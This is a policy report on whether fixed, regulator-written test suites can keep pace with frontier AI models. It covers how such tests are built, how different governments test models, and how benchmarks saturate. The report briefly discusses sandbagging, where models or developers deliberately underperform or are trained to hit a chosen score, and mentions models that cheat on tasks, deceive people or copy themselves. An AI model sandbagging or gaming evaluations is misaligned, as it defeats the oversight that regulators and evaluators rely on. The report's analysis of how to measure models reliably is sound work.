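# Can regulator-written test suites keep pace with frontier AI models?

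## What is a regulator-written test, and what are the alternatives?

A regulator-written test suite is a set of tasks for an AI model, a procedure for running them, and a pass mark or threshold, all fixed in advance by a public authority. The authority uses the result to decide whether the developer may release the model, what safeguards the model needs, or whether officials should look at it more closely. This report is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. NIST, the US standards agency, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to concentrate on in its description of the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US government's civilian centre for testing advanced AI.

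Lawmakers have not settled who should write and run such tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills, one still a discussion draft, that would each create a new regulator with a testing regime for advanced AI. One bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two would rely on independent verification organisations.

### The five pieces of a test

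In a hypothetical example, an authority wants to know whether a model can break into company networks. It writes 200 intrusion exercises, which are the test's items. Each hides a string of characters that the model can find only by getting in. The procedure gives the model a command line, a limit of one million tokens per exercise (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and five tries. The scoring rule counts an exercise as solved if the string appears in any of the five tries. The threshold is 40 per cent of exercises solved, and the law bars a developer whose model reaches it from releasing that model without a licence. A revision rule lets the authority change the suite every two years, after a public consultation.

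The authority could have left any of these open. It could have named the field, computer intrusion, and let testers choose the exercises. It could have asked for "the best available methods" instead of specifying a command line and a million tokens, or had a panel of experts judge the attempts. The law could refer to unacceptable risk without giving a number, though *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that experts should define and agree on a capability threshold while they design the test, rather than debate it during the evaluation. Once the results are known, people can argue for whichever threshold gives the outcome they want.

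An agency can also be free to replace test items whenever it likes, but it then needs good records. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, recommends numbering test versions like software releases, with a new major number for any significant change in design. Evaluators can then trace each result to the version that produced it.

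Specifying one part of a test may achieve little if another part is left open. Suppose a model solves each of the 200 exercises with probability 0.2 on any single try, and the tries are independent. Its expected score is 20 per cent if results are averaged over tries, and 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, or about 67 per cent, under the any-of-five rule. The model and the exercises are the same, but only the second score exceeds the 40 per cent threshold. If a law set the threshold but let the developer choose the number of tries, the developer would also control the outcome.

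### Who writes the test, and how fixed it is

Governments can get evidence about a model in three broad ways. The first is a fixed official specification, in which the authority sets the test items, procedure, scoring and threshold before it sees the model. The second is developer-run testing, in which the law requires the developer to test and usually to disclose something about the results, but the developer chooses the tests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's version, in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies check their claims. The third is adaptive red-teaming, in which people or programs look for failures and change their approach according to what they find. UK AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, gives an example in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*.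 Experts in a field test a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards, using the results of earlier automated tests to decide what to examine more closely.

These labels conflate who writes the test with how much of it stays fixed. All four combinations are possible, as some examples show.

| | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| **A public authority writes it** | An agency puts the same 500 questions to every model and applies one pass mark | Government experts spend three weeks with a model and try whatever looks promising |
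| **The developer writes it** | A company runs the same in-house exam on each new model and compares the score with a limit in its safety policy | Company staff attack a new model before release by any means they like |

Governments can be involved in writing tests to varying degrees. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes development by government, joint development with contractors, grants to third parties who work independently, and development by the AI company. Governments can also vary how much they fix in advance, for example by prescribing a test's method but not its content. NIST does something similar in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for anyone who runs such tests, and in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes how organisations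 can assemble their own assessments.

Who writes a test is a separate question from whether its items change. The criticism that official tests become outdated applies to any fixed test, including a company's in-house one. People who object to companies evaluating their own models are concerned with who writes the test, which has no bearing on whether its items should change from month to month.

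### Which way the score tempts people

A rule-out test aims to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For example, an authority might ask a model 300 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses and clear it for release if it answers fewer than a fifth correctly. Because a low score clears the model, the developer gains from lowering it. It can easily do so by prompting the model carelessly, allowing it little computing time, or training it to do badly on such questions, and the model may still have the knowledge being tested. Deliberate underperformance, by a model or its developer, is called sandbagging. Thurnherr and colleagues note that people can prompt or train models to hide particular capabilities, or even to hit a chosen score, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what a government can do to prevent companies from doing this among its open research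 questions.

In a conformity test, the authority wants to show that a model behaves as required, so the developer has an incentive to score high. The authority might send the model 1,000 requests for help with fraud and require it to refuse at least 990. An easy way to score high is to train the model on those requests or close copies of them (teaching to the test), but the model may then still help a fraudster who words the request differently.

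A trigger test determines which models receive closer review, without passing or failing any. An authority might give every new model a general reasoning exam and send those that score above 70 to a team of specialists. Some existing laws use a cruder trigger, the amount of computation used in training. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes this trigger as an initial filter, after which a developer above the threshold must carry out a fuller risk assessment that determines any further duties. A developer will want to score below 70 if review would delay its launch by two months, but above 70 if being selected for review would help it win government contracts or impress investors.

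The direction of a test matters because testers who are unskilled with a model tend to get low scores from it. In a conformity test, such as one for accurate medical advice, a low score hurts the developer, who will complain and help correct the error. In a rule-out test, a low score helps the developer, and nobody involved has a commercial reason to point out the error.

### Elicitation, or what a score describes

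Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computing power and extra training to bring out a model's full ability, which a plain question does not reveal. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

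Changing the computing budget alone can change a model's score substantially. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five hard benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), allowing far more tokens than testers usually do. The models could also resubmit their answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many fields, raising the budget from the customary 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, rose by a similar amount between 1 million and 10 million tokens, though the team used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. On a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks, the extra budget added about a third of a point.

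Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from telling the model whether each answer was right. The average rise was about 15 points with that feedback and about 8 without it. An ordinary user with a hard question has no such feedback. An attacker has something like it, because he can see whether he has broken in, so the feedback seems less artificial in the hacking exercises that McFadyen and colleagues also analysed. There the success rate of all ten models was still climbing at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the tests did not show how high it could go.

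They also found that newer models reach higher performance at large budgets, so a budget fixed today can understate the performance of next year's model more than that of this year's. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) adds that scores at a fixed budget can rank models in the wrong order.

A score depends on both the model and the procedure used to test it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". For a rule-out test, the authority wants to know the highest score that anybody with plausible resources could get from the model by varying the procedure. It measures only the score under the one procedure it tried, which, luck aside, can only be equal or lower, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability until somebody has worked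 hard to raise it.

This makes the procedure difficult to prescribe. The International Network advises evaluators to score every model the same way, but to let prompts and settings vary if the aim is to learn what a model is capable of, because testers learn little from a prompt that suits the model badly. It suggests tuning the prompts on one part of the items, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and reporting results only on the rest, which the testers must not look at while tuning. A regulator could write that method into a specification and leave the prompt itself open.

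### The case for fixed official tests

A fixed test makes results comparable. If every model faces the same items and scoring, and testers put equal effort into elicitation, an official can say that one company's model refuses fewer dangerous requests than another's, or that this year's model is better at breaking into networks than last year's. Red-team reports are harder to compare in this way, because two teams with different skills and amounts of time will find different things, and it can be hard to know whether the models differ or only the teams. A fixed test also treats developers equally, since a newcomer with twenty staff faces the same questions and pass mark as a company with a large lobbying office.

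Regulator-written tests also provide legal certainty. A developer that knows the threshold and the procedure can judge whether its model is likely to pass before it commits money to a launch. A court can check whether officials applied the rule correctly, which is harder when the decision rests on an expert's judgment. *From Principles to Rules* notes that companies also need to know whether a regulation covers their model before their duties under it begin. This is difficult because some duties may begin before training, when there is no model to examine.

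The remaining arguments concern who should write the tests. AI companies have much of the expertise, but they also have a conflict of interest when they write tests for their own products. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that outside evaluators may share this conflict if they depend on repeat business from the companies they assess. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recounts that developers also decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets out one remedy, an independent fund that selects and pays the evaluators so that those who finance an evaluation do not control it. A public authority with a legal right to inspect the model is a more direct remedy, and it also has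 to answer to a legislature and voters for its choices.

Other industries offer some support for a public role in testing. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine testing and auditing regimes. According to a summary by Thurnherr and colleagues, publicly accountable bodies tend to do more of the work where risks are high and information is sensitive, though too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient. Testing whether models can help with biological weapons looks like a natural candidate for public involvement, because the best questions may draw on classified material.

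Of these benefits, only comparability, equal treatment and certainty need a *fixed* test. A government red team is also independent of the developer and answers to the public, but it cannot easily offer those three. An authority weakens them whenever it revises its test to keep it relevant.

### The worry about pace

The models McFadyen and colleagues tested included three successive releases from each of two companies, all between May 2025 and March 2026. The hypothetical authority, with its two-year revision cycle, would not have changed a single test item during those releases. Legislation is even slower. Under the bill that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three, most measures would take effect only after 18 months.

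Academic research gives a rough idea of how far careful testing can fall behind new models. Gringras and Salahshoor placed the models tested in 12,668 papers on Epoch AI's scale of general capability and compared them with the best model publicly available at the time of each evaluation. The median paper's models trailed by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by roughly 4 points a year. The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers do not state when the testing happened. In the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the scale, the median gap was only 3.52 points. A regulator that tests each new model before release avoids this lag, but the test it uses may be old.

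When models reach the top of a test, the usual remedy is to write a harder one. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, grant that this has benefits but object that it treats each failure as an isolated technical fault and leaves governance always catching up. Waiting for the technology to settle is no better. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the choice an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench ineffective policies while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks.

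Whether fixed suites can keep pace depends on how long each one stays useful and how long the authority takes to prepare and approve a replacement. A suite's useful life runs from the day it takes effect to the day it stops informing the decision it was written for. If preparing and approving a replacement takes longer than that, the authority can work on several suites at once, but its staff must then write questions for models that nobody has built yet.

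## Which governments write tests for AI models today?

None of the governments described here requires a model to pass a fixed test of dangerous capabilities before its developer may release it. China comes closest, because it publishes pass marks that providers are supposed to meet when they register a service. But its test covers what a model writes, not what it can do, and the providers write the questions. The United States has ordered a government-written test of one dangerous capability, hacking, but the test is secret and developers can decline to take part. Elsewhere, developers choose the tests, or officials test models with the developers' agreement.

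| | What the authority fixes | Who runs the test | What follows from the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Risk categories and pass marks, with advice on sample sizes | The provider, or a firm it hires | A report that goes into the provider's filing |
| **United States (federal)** | A classified cyber benchmark and threshold | Government agencies, for developers that volunteer | A request for early access to the model |
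| **European Union** | A computing threshold for extra duties | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Duties to reduce the risks found |
| **United Kingdom** | Nothing in law | UK AISI, by agreement | Findings that the developer may act on |
| **California** | Nothing about the content of tests | The developer | Publication of a summary |

### China: an official pass mark for answers

Chinese providers of generative AI file their services with the authorities, and the filing includes a safety assessment. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out the rules for that assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration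 of China, it mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

Both documents describe a test with three banks of questions, from which the tester draws samples at random.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
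| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

An answer to a question from the largest bank is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. These include incitement to subvert state power, terrorism, gender discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets, defamation, and seriously inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. People judge one sample of answers, and software such as keyword filters judges another. The bank of questions that the model should answer covers subjects such as China's political system, history, customs, gender and health. Without these questions, a provider could pass by making its model refuse everything.

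Of the five pieces of a test, the authorities fix the threshold and much of the procedure. They only outline the scoring rule, leaving each provider to draw up its own criteria for recognising the risks. The provider also writes the test items, within quotas. Each of the 17 risks concerning "socialist core values" or discrimination needs at least 50 questions in the largest bank, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These quotas total 1,130 questions, so a provider with a bank of 2,000 can assign the remaining 870 to whichever risks its model handles best.

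The provider also decides how hard the questions are, and a 90 per cent pass mark means little until their difficulty is fixed. Even with difficult questions, the average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 each on terrorism, ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. A model that answered all 150 badly and the rest well would score about 92.5 per cent and pass.

The updating rule bears most directly on pace. Providers should renew their test questions at least once a month, far faster than any legislature or standards committee could, but this interval is only advice. In the 2024 document, providers "shall" update their question banks in a timely manner but "should" do so monthly, and TC260 states that failing to follow a "should" does not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard puts the 90 per cent pass mark in its main text, while the sizes of the banks,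 the monthly updates and the two refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The whole standard is formally a recommendation, as the T in its number indicates.

The authorities move more slowly. Twenty months passed between the release of the 2024 document and the national standard taking effect, and the bank sizes, sample sizes and pass marks in the table did not change. That may do little harm, since a list of forbidden kinds of content goes out of date more slowly than a set of questions. But the arrangement loses much of the comparability that makes official tests attractive, because if one company's model scores 93 per cent and another's scores 96, the difference may come from the questions.

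Providers can run the assessment themselves or hire a third party. Under the 2024 rules, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the work must sign an in-house report. A provider that misses a requirement must explain why. It may argue that other measures achieve the same effect, or describe how it plans to comply later, and its report then concludes that it has "partially met" the requirements. The authorities that handle the filing decide whether to allow a launch, and neither a pass nor a failure automatically determines their decision. Providers must also have a process for repeating the assessment after important updates to a model.

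This may be less strict in practice than it appears. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which all build AI models, helped draft the 2025 standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

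The Chinese test checks whether a service's content conforms to standards of acceptable behavior. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to would rightly do well. An official would learn almost nothing from the test about whether someone could get the recipe by retraining the model. The 2024 document also told providers to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but it included no tests for any of these. The national standard has no equivalent chapter.

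### United States: a secret benchmark without a licence

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, defence and homeland security departments 60 days to set up a procedure for advanced models.

The agencies must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that measures how capable AI models are in cyber operations, and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials. This is a trigger test, as defined earlier.

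Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, the framework lets them give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", which they and the government choose together. These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The order sets no minimum period for government access, and it does not describe what government testers should do with the time or give them a veto at the end.

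The section ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use the order as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, but Congress could still create one, and the provision does not affect the government's other powers.

The administration has already taken models out of use without a finished official test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. All this happened before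 the benchmark was due on 1 August.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the benchmark will keep pace, because the order specifies only the field and the official who decides. Everything else about the test is classified or was still to be settled. The word "maintain" implies that the agencies will revise the benchmark. They can do so without a public consultation, so in principle they could replace test items faster than any other authority discussed here, provided they have the staff and money. The order provides no new funding, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unclear what resources the benchmarking will require and which organisations should do the technical work.

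Secrecy also means few people can notice a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch errors. This would matter most if the benchmark became too easy or the threshold became outdated, because outsiders could not tell without seeing scores. A later section covers whether secrecy protects a test well enough to justify this drawback.

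Voluntary participation limits the scheme further, because a developer that expects its model to cross the threshold can avoid that result by not asking for a review. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria for covered models are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models. An official told reporters that it had met the deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September,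 when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The government's civilian testers, at CAISSI, have a smaller part in this scheme, since the order gives their parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. CAISSI was called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, until 2026, when it was renamed to follow the president's preference for calling AI "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Under separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST can examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover other frontier developers.

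The centre has also worked with the data company Scale AI on the chemistry benchmark DualChem. This work shows that a public body can help write fixed test items in a sensitive field, but the executive order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model's chemistry score has no consequences under it. The centre has reportedly stopped publishing reports on the models it examines, and the lack of disclosure has led to litigation.

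Meanwhile, the White House has turned to private auditors for broader oversight. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that relies on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December, with standards for the controls to follow in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor can check whether a company tested its model as promised, but that does not give the government its own test.

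### European Union: a duty to use the state of the art

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (Article 55). Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This threshold measures computing power, but the European Commission can also designate a model below it using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, number of users and benchmark results.

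The Commission can therefore use benchmark scores to help decide which models face the extra duties, which would make the benchmarks a trigger test. But neither the article nor the annex specifies a benchmark or a score. The Commission can change the computing threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This is quicker than amending the Act, though the Commission still has to agree on a benchmark and defend it.

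Once a model is in the class, its developer must evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also attack the model to find its weaknesses, document this testing, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. In July 2025 the Commission published the Code of Practice as a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. They may use question sets, red-teaming, simulations or studies of how much a model helps people with a task. They also agree to draw out the model's abilities about as well as a likely attacker could, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators.

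So the Union sets neither the test items nor a pass mark for capability. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and report to the Commission's AI Office before they put a model on the market, but they do not have to wait for its approval. The phrase "state of the art" means that a developer's duty grows as testing methods improve, without an amendment. This reduces legal certainty, because a company cannot look up what currently counts as the state of the art and may disagree with the AI Office about whether an earlier evaluation still qualifies.

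Under the Act, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and, as in the United States, the power to stop a model does not depend on a fixed test.

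### United Kingdom: expert testers without legal powers

The United Kingdom has some of the most experienced government testers, but no law requires companies to give them access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating frontier models before release. They warn that its access to those models is under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

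The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), stresses that UK AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act when the institute's safety assessment differs from its own. The committee lists ten gaps in the British framework, including no legal powers to obtain models, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and no power to halt deployment. It also finds that the country has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, a gap that more access to models would not fill. UK AISI could measure a model's hacking ability precisely and still have no official threshold to compare the result with.

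Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, told the Doha Forum on 5 December that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, comparable to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, including for models whose weights anybody can download. She argued that "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026). This is a strong argument for testing downloadable models early, because a regulator that finds a fault after release cannot withdraw the copies.

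The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British testing law the next day, saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that companies in the United States and China build the leading models, and that they might withhold their newest products if Britain alone imposed conditions, leaving it without the tools it needs to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks.

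Reynolds's objection to Britain acting alone has some force, since a medium-sized market has limited leverage over foreign developers and British firms rely on their products. But it has little bearing on whether testing works, and the government itself wants independent verification as part of an international agreement. According to Business Quarter, the government hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". He also expects UK AISI to take a significant role in shaping technical standards.

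Neither side of this argument is asking for a fixed official exam. Metreweli asked for access, which would let researchers choose their own methods. A law granting that access would turn UK AISI's current practice into a right without requiring it to publish questions or a pass mark. The work would also need staff. Metreweli contrasted the institute's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, about 25,000 times as much. The ratio exaggerates the mismatch because most of that spending has nothing to do with safety testing, but an authority that also had to write and renew official test suites would have to staff that work from the same budget.

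### California, New York and Illinois: duties to publish and report

The American states with frontier AI laws regulate what developers disclose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and which thresholds prompt them to act. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who examine the law, expect California's implementation to influence other governments.

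New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also chosen to require publication and reporting. None of the three states writes test items or sets a score that a model must reach.

Developers can change their tests whenever they like under these laws, so the laws cannot become outdated in the way an official exam can. But the state has little control over how demanding the tests are. A Californian developer faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish its framework, makes false statements about the risks or breaks its own published rules. It still meets its testing duties under the Act if it sets a lenient threshold, tests the model against it and publishes an honest summary.

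## How long does a fixed test stay useful?

An authority that fixes a test in law needs it to last at least until the next revision. A test of what models can do loses its value once the best models score close to the maximum, because it no longer separates them or shows the upper limit of their ability. Researchers call this saturation. Two suites of software and hacking tasks, one from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the other from UK AISI, came close to saturation in the first half of 2026. At the pace of progress both organisations have measured, a test that took a year to write might stay useful for about four months, while one that took two months might last more than a year.

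### What a near-perfect score leaves out

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams, explains why high scores carry so little information. It places the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each item on a single scale. In a common version, a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

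The number a describes how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each further unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

Testers learn most from an item when they cannot predict the result. Each item contributes information equal to a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of solving the item and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. When a = 1, an item the model solves half the time contributes 0.25, but one it solves 95 per cent of the time contributes just under 0.05.

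Suppose an authority has 200 items of equal difficulty, all with a = 1.

| Model's lead over the items | Expected score | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 0.14 |
| 1 unit | 73% | 0.16 |
| 3 units | 95% | 0.33 |
| 5 units | 99% | 0.87 |

When the model is three units ahead, the authority would need about 1,100 items of the same difficulty to reduce the error to 0.14. It could get the same precision from 200 items three units harder, so writing more easy items is a poor way to fix saturation.

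A perfect score is worse still, because it sets no upper limit on the model's ability, which the authority needs in a rule-out test. A model about 4.2 units above the items would solve all 200 roughly one time in twenty, so an authority that sees a perfect score can be fairly confident that the model is at least that able. But a model 10 units above the items would almost always get the same score.

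Real suites are more complicated than this example. A model may be good at breaking encryption and poor at attacking websites, so one number for "hacking ability" can mislead. Models also tend to pass or fail items from the same template together, which makes the true error larger than the formula gives.

### CAISI's capability scale

In April 2026 CAISI used this approach to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anybody can download. CAISI built its scale from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the simplest version of the theory, which assumes every task is equally good at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones, and gave the five fields equal weight. On this scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task.

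DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95 per cent interval of just under 30 points either way. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over the DeepSeek model corresponds to roughly 13 times the odds of success. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

Some of the benchmarks would have shown almost none of this on their own.

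| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

An authority that relied on the mathematics competition would have seen no difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The hacking benchmark separates them clearly, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only part of the benchmark.

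With a common scale, an authority can retire saturated benchmarks and still compare new models with old ones, as long as it runs some models on both the old tests and the new. But the scale averages over different abilities. In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was closer to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A regulator that looked only at the general score would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

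### METR runs short of long tasks

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

To measure how long its tasks are, METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve, like the one in item response theory, to the model's success rate at different task lengths. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish such tasks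 several times faster than people do.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. The extra tasks made its results for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

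Enlarging the suite also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A research group can accept such changes in exchange for a better suite, but a regulator would find them awkward. If a law had set a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have been below it on the old suite and above it on the new one, with no change to the model.

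The improvement did not last long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that these intervals become much wider when a suite is nearly saturated. In mid-January Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March thought that forecast was much too low.

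Statistical choices also began to matter more. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on older ones. When a model fails many tasks, the data largely determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent, but the fewer it fails, the more the result depends on the curve shape the analyst assumes.

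On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its published results and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. If a law had depended on whether a model could do a 40-hour week's work, METR could not have reliably confirmed that it could.

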